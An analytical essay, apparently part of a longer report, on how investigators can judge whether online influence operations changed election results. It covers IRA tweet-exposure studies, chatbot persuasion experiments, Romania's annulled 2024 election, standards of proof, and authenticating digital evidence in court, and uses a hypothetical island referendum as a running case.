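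The 84% probably overstates the failure. The totals seem to include retweets, and people usually like the original tweet instead. Also, 44% of the tweets came from a pro-China network that posted mostly about subjects like Hong Kong, Taiwan and Xinjiang and hardly mentioned the midterms. And many people read posts without liking them.

The total also includes some exceptions. One network of 16 accounts, which Twitter's technical data placed in Iran and possibly Israel, collected almost 1.36 million likes, or about 55 per tweet. One of its personas had 24,319 followers. Her most liked tweet, with 29,120 likes, reported that Zelenskyy had turned down asylum. American readers could have learned this from any newspaper, so the likes are poor evidence that she influenced anyone's vote.

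Another persona, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive advocacy group and had only 2,244 followers. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on his Facebook page, and John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, replied to thank it for its support. Most such replies were routine courtesies, but a count of likes would not have included them.

DiResta has since summed up the lesson as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Before the November 2026 midterms, analysts took much the same view of Spamouflage, a long-running campaign linked to China. Four days before the vote, Graphika reported that accounts tied to the campaign were posing as American voters on X and questioning the integrity of the election. Linvill saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation", according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage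 accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). One account that Graphika flagged had more than 200,000 followers, but it presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked or sold it, and many of its followers may never have been interested in American politics.

Occasionally a post or account does reach a large audience. Michigan Public (2024) reported that one Spamouflage video on TikTok got 1.5 million views before it was removed. According to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), an AI-generated soldier who posed beside Trump on Instagram gained nearly a million followers before her account was suspended. Her followers presumably already liked Trump.

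Findings published since the midterms include little about how many voters foreign accounts reached. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, from 24 November, found that rumours of election fraud were plentiful but faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results. Democrats did better than the polls had predicted, but polls can be wrong for many reasons, including unrepresentative samples and voters who decide late.

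Official reviews can take even longer. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described a classified assessment that officials completed in 2025 but had not released by September 2026. According to anonymous sources, the assessment found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, but found no evidence that any had successfully interfered. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the agencies tried to measure changed votes or simply found no sign of them.

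### Linking tweets to voters

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to follow a campaign from exposure to vote. It used a YouGov survey of 1,496 Americans, run in three waves between April and October 2016. YouGov asked the same people after the election how they had voted. They had also shared their Twitter names, which allowed the collection of all 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts the respondents followed. The researchers then searched these for tweets from accounts that Twitter later linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans.

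The researchers roughly estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's tweets. But 1% of the 1,496 respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained 106 tweets a day from national news media, 35 from politicians and about 4 from the agency, though the median respondent's feed contained none from the agency.

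Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in voting, perceived polarisation or opinions on issues. They estimated that exposure had lowered the Trump vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

A null result like this rules out large effects but not small ones. To judge whether a small effect could have mattered, the researchers pointed to Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points. They called it his closest win, although he won Michigan by only about 0.23. Wisconsin is still the right test, because Clinton would have needed to win all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and of those, Trump's margin was largest in Wisconsin.

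Comparing 0.78 directly with 0.77 is misleading, though. A person who switches from Clinton to Trump moves the margin by two votes, so if 0.78% of people switched, the margin would move by 1.56 points. But the estimate covers only Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and the tweets affected nobody else, the overall margin would move by 0.21 × 1.56, or about 0.33 points. Even the top of the interval is too small to have flipped Wisconsin, though it could have flipped Michigan.

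The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- The researchers could see which tweets were available in a person's feed but not which ones she read.
- Nobody assigned the tweets at random, so heavily exposed people may have differed from others in ways the survey missed.
- The study covers one platform and only the accounts that Twitter identified. It can't measure the effect of hacked emails or of posts on Facebook.
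- With exposure this concentrated, the estimates depend heavily on a few people, most of them committed Republicans. An operation that reached undecided voters might have had a different effect.

The study was possible because somebody had surveyed the voters before the campaign. An earlier study of the same Russian accounts had to use data from a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The referendum committee is in a worse position because its opinion polls don't record what each respondent saw.

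### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The Russian tweets came from people. Experiments with language models have found much larger effects, but under very different conditions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and many then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them. In the third experiment, the average chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive moved them by 15.9.

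A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If that share applied to the 9.4 points, 3.4 to 3.9 points would remain.

People seem harder to persuade about candidates they know well. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

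An investigator can't apply these figures to the *Courier*'s promoters. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part, and their conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Someone reading a feed may give a post two seconds and can scroll past at the first sentence she dislikes. The experiments also exposed people to arguments they disagreed with, while operations often reach mainly people who already agree. An operation's posts also compete with other messages. The average respondent in the Twitter study had about 35 tweets from news media and politicians in her feed for every Russian one.

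An operation can also shift opinions without changing votes. A Yes voter whose agreement with the *Courier* rises from 20 to 29 will probably still vote Yes.

Political advertising is a closer comparison, because people mostly see adverts without asking to. Eady and colleagues cite experiments in which Facebook adverts and campaign videos changed vote choice by an estimated 0.7 percentage points or so. They suggest treating this as an upper limit on the effect of the Russian tweets, since campaigns aim their adverts more carefully.

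That limit may not apply to an operation whose AI agents argue with people one at a time, as the Zurich researchers' invented personas did on Reddit. Such exchanges are much more like the chatbot experiments. They also reach fewer people, because a stranger has to be willing to argue back. The student saved only the promoters' posting times, so the committee can't tell whether any promoter held long conversations with islanders.

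### 50,000 switchers

Suppose 10 million people vote, and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. Every person who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the loser needs 50,000 more switchers to draw level:

switchers needed = lead / 2

switchers gained = voters reached × net share who switched

An operation that needed to gain 50,000 votes would have gained only 5,000 if it reached one million voters and switched 0.5% of them. To gain 50,000, it would have had to switch 5% of those voters, or reach all 10 million voters and switch 0.5%.

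Investigators usually know the winning margin exactly but have to guess how many votes the operation changed. They rarely know how many different voters saw the material, so they use a view count instead. They take the share who switched from research on adverts or from experiments. That share has to be a net figure, because some voters may notice the fakery and turn against the side it favours. A voter who changes her mind three weeks before the election may also change it back before voting.

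Rough estimates can still be enough to rule out a changed result. If the operation reached between 300,000 and 3 million voters and switched between 0.1% and 1% of them, it gained between 300 and 30,000 votes, fewer than the 50,000 it needed. An investigator who can defend those ranges could conclude that the operation very probably didn't change the result.

The port referendum is harder because it was smaller and nearly as close. Yes needed 3,001 voters to switch, which is 0.73% of the 410,000 who voted. If the *Courier* had reached every voter and persuaded 0.7%, as the adverts did, it would have switched 2,870 votes. That is 131 too few, a gap much too small to settle whether it changed the result. If it had reached only the 30,000 voters in the invented platform records, the same rate would have switched 210 votes.

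### Effects that the margin calculation misses

The case that operations matter is strongest in close contests. If the lead among 10 million voters had been 1,000 instead of 100,000, the operation that switched 5,000 voters would have switched about ten times as many as it needed. But rain in one city, a candidate's bad interview or a broken voting machine could also have been enough. The operation could be one of several things without which the result would have been different, and an investigator would be wrong to call it *the* cause.

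An operator may also try to keep voters at home, especially in districts that favour the other side. An opponent's supporter who abstains moves the margin by one vote, while one who switches sides moves it by two, but it may be easier to frighten her or give her the wrong polling hours than to change her opinions. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* predicts, but does not show, that deepfakes will be used this way. Suppression is easier to investigate than persuasion in one respect, because officials publish turnout by district and, in the United States, records of who voted. An investigator could compare turnout in the targeted districts with turnout in similar districts that were not targeted.

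The effects of harassment are even harder to measure. Linvill thinks Spamouflage is better at suppressing information than at persuading Americans, since its accounts often attack members of the Chinese diaspora. If a dissident stops writing because of such attacks, view counts don't include the articles she would have published.

Other effects pass through people or systems that voters trust more than an unknown account. US Vice-President JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's invented stories, according to Meduza (2026). A count of the network's own views would miss everyone who heard the story from Vance. Jackson and Hendrix report that the Clemson researchers who measured the false stories about Zelenskyy also tracked Google searches for them. A search is better evidence of interest than a view because someone had to type it, but that person may have doubted the story.

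Chatbots can pass on false stories too. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* linked the video to Russia and reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. A voter who asked one of these tools about Talarico might have believed the answer without seeing the video. Only Google and Microsoft could count such answers or tell which voters to survey.

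Some operations may not be intended to change votes. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes the Russian material as intended to deepen divisions and erode confidence in democracy. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 influence campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

An accusation can therefore help the operator and hurt people who had nothing to do with the operation. DiResta notes that X reported 200 accounts posting about data centres, which politicians turned into 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to the centres. She warns that such claims give people an excuse to dismiss real opponents. If the committee announced that the *Courier* had decided the referendum, it would be telling 208,000 No voters that somebody had tricked them, without being able to show that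 this was true of any of them.

### Designs that could find an effect

An ideal experiment would show an operation's posts to a random half of the voters, but Eady and colleagues point out that ethics and law rule this out. Investigators can instead look for cases where some voters did not see the posts for reasons unrelated to their politics.

A staggered takedown is one such case. Suppose the promoters had posted in the local groups of 40 towns, and the platform had removed them from the groups in 20 towns three weeks before the vote and from the rest the day after it. If support for No rose by 1.0 points in the early towns and 1.6 in the late ones, the personas' extra three weeks of posting might account for the 0.6-point difference.

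This comparison works only if opinion in the two sets of towns would have changed in the same way without the removals. The investigator should check that it did so before the first removals. She should also ask why the platform started where it did, because a platform that removes the busiest personas first has chosen the towns where the operation was strongest. Official results by town can replace polls for the final measurement. The committee can use this design only if the platform removed some of the 300 promoters before the vote, because otherwise there are no towns with early removals to compare with the rest.

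A platform's exposure logs would allow a more precise test. Platforms constantly run experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of the ranking, so two similar users may see different posts. If one version showed far more of the operation's posts than another, the platform could compare what happened to the two groups. Outsiders can reproduce a small part of this. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter’s Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts to record what Twitter's recommended and chronological timelines showed during the 2022 midterms, and found that the recommended timeline measurably influenced exposure. This method measures exposure but not its effect on votes, and researchers have to set up the accounts before the campaign.

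Any such test needs very large groups, because the likely effects are so small. For a vote near 50–50, the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d*, is roughly:

*n* = 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

Detecting a difference of half a percentage point (*d* = 0.005) takes about 160,000 people in each group (*n*), so an island with 410,000 voters could barely fill both groups. Surveying the same people before and after reduces the number needed, which is partly how Eady and colleagues could work with 1,496.

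The committee would do better to ask the platform how many different islanders were shown the promoters' posts. If the answer were 30,000, the *Courier* would have needed to switch 10% of them, far more than adverts achieve, and the committee could report that the posts very probably didn't decide the vote. If it were 300,000, switching just over 1% would have been enough, and the committee would have to leave the question open.

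## What standard of proof do courts and election authorities apply?

If the committee publishes its evidence, several bodies could act on it, and each would need a different amount of proof. The platform removed the *Courier*'s 300 promoters because it believed they had broken its rules. A prosecutor who wanted to jail the marketing firm's director, or a judge who wanted to order a new referendum, would need much more proof than the platform did.

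| Decision | Who makes it | What they need | How the other side can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing accounts | The platform | Its own belief that the accounts broke its rules | An appeal to the platform; in the EU, also an outside dispute body |
| Public attribution | A government, company or researcher | No legal minimum; usually a stated confidence level | A rebuttal or a libel suit |
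| EU sanctions | The member states' governments, in the Council | A "sufficiently solid factual basis" | A case before the EU's General Court |
| Civil judgment | A judge or jury | More likely than not; more for some claims, such as fraud in many US states | A trial and an appeal |
| Criminal conviction | A judge or jury | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A trial, with the right to question witnesses, and an appeal |
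| Annulling an election | A court or election authority | Proven irregularities that may have changed the result; more likely than not in some countries | Varies; sometimes there is no appeal |

Courts also decide different questions in these cases. A criminal court can convict someone of buying votes without deciding whether the votes changed the result, and a court can annul an election without knowing who interfered with it.

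The EU's top court set the test for sanctions in 2013, in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a terrorism list. EU authorities must be able to substantiate at least one of their stated reasons, and that reason must be enough by itself to justify the sanctions. They can freeze someone's assets this way without a criminal trial. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the former American police officer linked to the CopyCop sites.

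The committee earlier put the chance that the marketing firm ran the *Courier* and the shipping company paid for it at about 68%. A judge who agreed could rule against the shipping company in a civil case but would have to acquit in a criminal one.

### When irregularities can cancel a vote

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) contains the most detailed guidance on annulling elections. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote the report after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, but it did not judge that decision.

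The Commission set two conditions. Clearly established facts must prove significant irregularities, and the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. The Commission thought that requiring proof of a changed result would be too strict, but it wanted "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. When a court acts on its own initiative, with no complainant to carry the burden of proof, the judges must explain what evidence convinced them.

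Countries apply different standards of proof to the second condition. The Commission lists Norway and Romania among those that seem to require that the irregularities more likely than not affected the result. Germany's constitutional court requires a concrete and "not entirely remote" possibility that they did. Austria's requires even less. It annulled the 2016 presidential run-off, without evidence that anyone had manipulated the count, because officials had mishandled nearly 78,000 postal votes and the winner's lead was only about 31,000.

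For online campaigning, there is no such number to compare with the lead. The Commission also found it hard to see how the content of a candidate's campaign messages could justify annulment, because freedom of expression protects most political statements. It thought breaches of the rules on campaign money and transparency could be grounds for annulment. A candidate who does well on social media has not necessarily broken those rules, and a judge has to decide whether support from third parties broke them.

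For the committee, this makes the shipping company's invoice more important than the AI-written articles. Publishing such articles against a port was probably legal in April 2026, but secretly paying for a campaign may not have been. If the invoice is genuine and the payment broke the law, the second condition depends on how many islanders the platform says the promoters reached. If they reached only 30,000, hardly any court would annul the result. If they reached 300,000, a German judge might find that the possibility of a changed result was not entirely remote, while a Norwegian judge would probably find a changed result less likely than not.

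### How Romania annulled an election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round, and after a recount the court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the country's intelligence agencies. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court reopened the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election.

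Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises the court's reasons. One candidate had benefited from non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI, including misuse of platforms' algorithms. His promotional material lacked the labels required on election advertising, and his declaration of zero spending contradicted the intelligence notes.

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) contains the main allegations about TikTok. It describes a network of 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. 797 of them dated back as far as 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Organisers on the messaging app Telegram told supporters which hashtags and emoji to use and how to alter a video so that TikTok would treat it as original.

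The service also reported that the accounts shared no IP addresses, and it treated this as a deliberate method. But 25,000 real supporters on their own phones would also have mostly separate addresses. Perfect separation might be slightly suspicious, since mobile operators often put many customers behind one address, but the service gave no comparison with ordinary Romanian accounts. Outsiders had no list of the 25,000 accounts to check.

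TikTok's own figures in the same note were much smaller. It found 1,183 accounts using one campaign hashtag, of which 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. Most of the others belonged to real people who supported him voluntarily. The main Telegram channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most of them joined after the vote they were alleged to have influenced.

The evidence about money was stronger. TikTok confirmed that a user called "bogpr", the businessman Bogdan Peșchir, had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts that promoted Georgescu. Payment records can't show whether Georgescu arranged this, but they make it hard to believe that the campaign cost nothing.

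Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argued that the notes gave no concrete basis for claims of a Russian attack or of links between Russia and Georgescu's campaign. That is largely right for the first note, which mentions a separate network tied to the Russian outlet Sputnik but doesn't connect it to Georgescu. Brussels Signal went too far in writing that the documents made no suggestion of foreign funding, because the same note describes a South African agency that offered influencers €1,000 to share a Georgescu video. It also mocked the 797 accounts for being older than TikTok's name, but that objection is weak because TikTok absorbed the users of an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018.

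### What investigators have found since

The court gave AI as one of its reasons, but the first intelligence note never mentions it. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation algorithm, in which case "AI" would describe how the posts spread, not who wrote them. Prosecutor General Alex Florența went further in September 2025. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) quotes him on an "inflation" of AI-made messages that stirred up tension, but does not explain how prosecutors identified them or how many there were. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish how much of the pro-Georgescu material AI produced.

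Coordination is the best-supported claim. TikTok removed a network of 27,217 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had used to promote Georgescu and AUR, a nationalist party. The accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each on average, and mostly posted comments. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes leaked case files on another network of more than 20,000 accounts, which prosecutors said had produced over 2.1 million comments. The operators had registered these accounts with email addresses that began with "ushakov" or "aleksandrov" and ended in five random characters. Thousands of independent voters would not choose such addresses, so this is much better evidence than the separate IP addresses.

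Ernst reports in *Romanian president says elections were annulled* that Iohannis admitted there was not enough direct evidence to name Russia. Florența later identified four companies with "clear links" to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the campaign. This supports the claim that Russian actors were active, but doesn't by itself show that they ran Georgescu's promotion. The emails in the leaked files used a Russian service, rambler.ru, and the controlling computers had Turkish IP addresses, but customers anywhere could have registered the email accounts and rented the IP addresses.

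One part of the campaign turned out to have a Romanian client. The intelligence service had listed a hashtag about "balance and verticality" as indirect promotion of Georgescu. Journalists and the tax authority later found that an agency working for PNL, a rival party, had commissioned the influencers who used it. The agency says somebody changed its hashtag on the platform FameUp without its involvement, and FameUp denies working for Georgescu. Whoever is right, an investigator who assumed that the client was the candidate who benefited would have named the wrong client.

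Georgescu's TikTok account gained 52 million views in the week beginning 18 November. In a survey of Romanians aged 18 to 35, 73% said they had seen content about him often or very often. Nobody has separated the views that came from paid or fake promotion from those from real supporters.

The unlawful promotion of Georgescu quite plausibly affected the outcome, but it remains open whether this is more likely than not. He finished about 351,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. If one in six of his voters turned out only because of the promotion, it put him in the run-off. If the promotion instead won him votes that would have split evenly between the two candidates behind him, one in nine would have been enough. Only 2,740 votes separated those two candidates, so a much smaller effect could have decided which of them faced him. Georgescu was also little known, and such candidates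 probably gain more from exposure than famous ones. Šlerka notes that the court did not address the effect on votes.

Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, quotes the president's office as defending the ruling on the grounds that judges don't have to measure the impact of media campaigns "sociologically". The office added that the distortion was evident because Georgescu had risen from 3% in the polls to 23% of the vote in two weeks. The Venice Commission's guidance partly supports the first argument, since it doesn't require proof that the result changed. The second argument is weaker because voters may also have responded to lawful videos or to anger at the other candidates, and the polls may have missed some of his supporters.

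The same statement conceded that the evidence was "incomplete at the time of the ruling" because there had been no time to check it, but said later checks had confirmed it. Critics' main objection is that the judges ruled before the evidence was checked. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), published on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". JD Vance said it rested on an intelligence agency's "flimsy suspicions", according to *Romania's canceled elections*. Even if later checks support the judges' conclusion, they don't show that the judges had enough evidence when they ruled.

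The court's defenders can reply that waiting would also have done harm, since the run-off was two days away and a president losing office after two years would have caused a worse crisis. Under the Venice Commission's test, judges consider whether annulment would do less harm than accepting a flawed result. They may also consider a state's sovereignty when the consequences of a foreign attack are uncertain. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but not for leaving out the reasoning about effect.

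### Two years without a report

Prosecutors have brought several cases, but none would settle whether the operation changed the result. Peșchir faces 265 counts of bribing voters with TikTok gifts worth about $879,000. A conviction would prove that he paid 265 people to influence their votes, in an election with more than nine million voters. Georgescu went on trial on 9 September 2026 with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others. According to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026), prosecutors accuse them of planning to turn protests violent after the annulment. Because that charge concerns events after the election, a guilty verdict would not be evidence that the earlier TikTok campaign had worked.

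Prosecutors are also examining the annulment. *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026) reports that they opened a criminal file in July 2026 after 600 complaints, without naming a suspect. On 23 November AUR published a report of more than 430 pages attacking the annulment.

The European Commission's proceedings against TikTok, opened in December 2024 after the preservation order, examine whether the company managed the risks that its recommendations and paid political content posed to elections. The Commission needed only to suspect a breach to open them. A final decision against TikTok would establish that the company had broken its duties, but not that Romanians had voted differently as a result.

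Four days after AUR's report, President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, said that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence. Elbers (2026), in *2024*, reports that Dan clarified within hours that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the election. Both statements can be true, but they make the public case for the annulment narrower than many of its supporters had assumed. Dan had promised a full explanation, and now suggests that a wider review of Russian influence may replace it. On 6 December 2026, the second anniversary of the annulment, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that no report had appeared.

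### From a deleted post to a court exhibit

A court will not consider online evidence until the party offering it shows that it is what they say it is. Suppose one of the committee's 40 screenshots shows the "local nurse" claiming that the new port would close the island's maternity ward. The post is no longer online, and a prosecutor wants to use the screenshot against the marketing firm's director.

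| When | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| April | An islander takes a screenshot and sends her sister the link | She can testify that she saw the post; the link contains its ID number |
| December, day 1 | An investigator copies the original image from her phone and computes its hash | Anyone can check later that the copy is unchanged |
| December, day 1 | A trusted service signs the hash with the time | The file existed in this form by that date |
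| December, day 2 | The investigator stores one copy untouched and logs everyone who handles the other | The chain of custody, meaning the documented history of who collected, held and copied the evidence |
| January | Under a court order, the platform produces the post, its publication time and the account's logins, with a signed certificate | The nurse's account published these words at this time |

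The hash shows only that nobody has altered the file since December. If the islander had edited the picture in April, the investigator would have preserved a forgery. The platform's record solves this problem because the islander couldn't have changed it. If the platform has deleted its record, the prosecutor has to rely on the islander's testimony, the sister's message and any other copies.

The exhibit would then prove that the account published the post, but not who was using the account. To prove that, the prosecutor needs login records that match the firm's office or an employee who admits running the persona.

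The main guide to this work is the Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN's human rights office published in 2020. Under the protocol, investigators should save a page's address, source code, full appearance, embedded media and metadata, along with a hash and a note of who collected it and how. They should also record their searches, so that others can see what they looked for and might have missed. The protocol isn't law, and a judge can admit evidence from someone who has never heard of it, but an investigator who followed it will find questions in court much easier to answer. Notes the student wrote in December would carry less weight than notes written during the campaign.

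### Detectors and disputed media in American courts

US federal courts set a low standard for authenticity. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. The jury then decides whether it is. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify electronic records, or copies whose hash values match the originals, instead of authenticating them in court.

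The standard for admitting evidence is low, but prosecutors can still fail to meet it. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), an appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had used a profile page from the Russian network VK without showing that the defendant had created it. The page had his name and photo, but anyone could have added those. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), another appeals court held that Facebook's certificate could prove that messages had passed between accounts, but not who had written them. Prosecutors won that case because they had other evidence of authorship. Both rulings matter for influence operations because the name on an account is usually false.

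AI detection results face a harder test because they are closer to expert opinion than to a record. Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A vendor's advertised figure would not establish the error rate for an islander's 40-word post. The committee's estimate that AI wrote about 89% of the archived *Courier* articles would be easier to defend than a finding about any single article, if the expert had measured the errors on old island newspapers. Investigators can use a prompt leak as evidence without a detector if they prove that the archived page is genuine.

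A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting a detector's printout without an expert. Federal rule-makers drafted Rule 707 to prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. They published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule was not in force in December 2026 and could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court and Congress must review it first. Some critics feared that setting out how to offer AI output without an expert would encourage parties to do so.

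Rule 707 doesn't cover deepfakes, meaning fakes that one side presents as real recordings. The rule-makers drafted a separate provision for these and held it in reserve. Under that draft, a party objecting to an item would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than Rule 901 sets.

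The first step matters because a bare claim of fakery is easy to make. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge refused to accept that fame could shield a person's recorded statements. Courts also encounter real fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge concluded that a video of a supposed witness was a deepfake and dismissed the case. If the marketing firm's director claimed that the nurse's post was a forgery, the prosecutor could answer with the platform's certified record. A leaked audio recording with no known source would be much harder to defend against the same claim.

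### Evidence the accused cannot see

Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the judges had given him no chance to refute the accusations. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the court rejected the case without examining the evidence. It explained that the Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures, and that its fair-trial guarantee covers civil rights and criminal charges but not the right to stand for president. The decision therefore doesn't endorse the annulment, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

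The Venice Commission's guidance is closer to Georgescu's complaint. The Commission says that affected candidates should be able to submit evidence and arguments even when a court acts on its own initiative, and that judges must not annul an election solely on classified intelligence. The Romanian notes had been public for only two days when the court ruled, and the data behind them had not been released. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, in *Venice Commission*, argues that the annulment violated the Commission's standards, and its criticism is hard to answer on the right to be heard.

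Agencies and platforms have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. An agency that reveals how it intercepted a message may lose the ability to intercept others, and a platform that publishes its detection methods helps operators evade them. In sanctions cases, EU judges read the secret material themselves and decide whether the secrecy is justified. They can ask for a summary that the sanctioned person may see, and can give undisclosed evidence less weight. This protects sources, but a judge who reads the material without the accused may not know what innocent explanation the accused would have offered.

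Company telemetry raises a milder form of the same conflict. Login times and IP addresses are ordinary business records that a platform can certify. The label "inauthentic" is the platform's judgement based on those records, so a court should treat it as an opinion that the other side may test. TikTok could certify when 27,217 accounts logged in, but a witness would have to explain how it labelled them inauthentic and where the method can go wrong.

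Under a confidentiality order, the committee could ask the platform for the 300 promoters' records and have an expert acceptable to both referendum campaigns examine them. The expert could report how many accounts looked fake and why, without publishing anyone's address.
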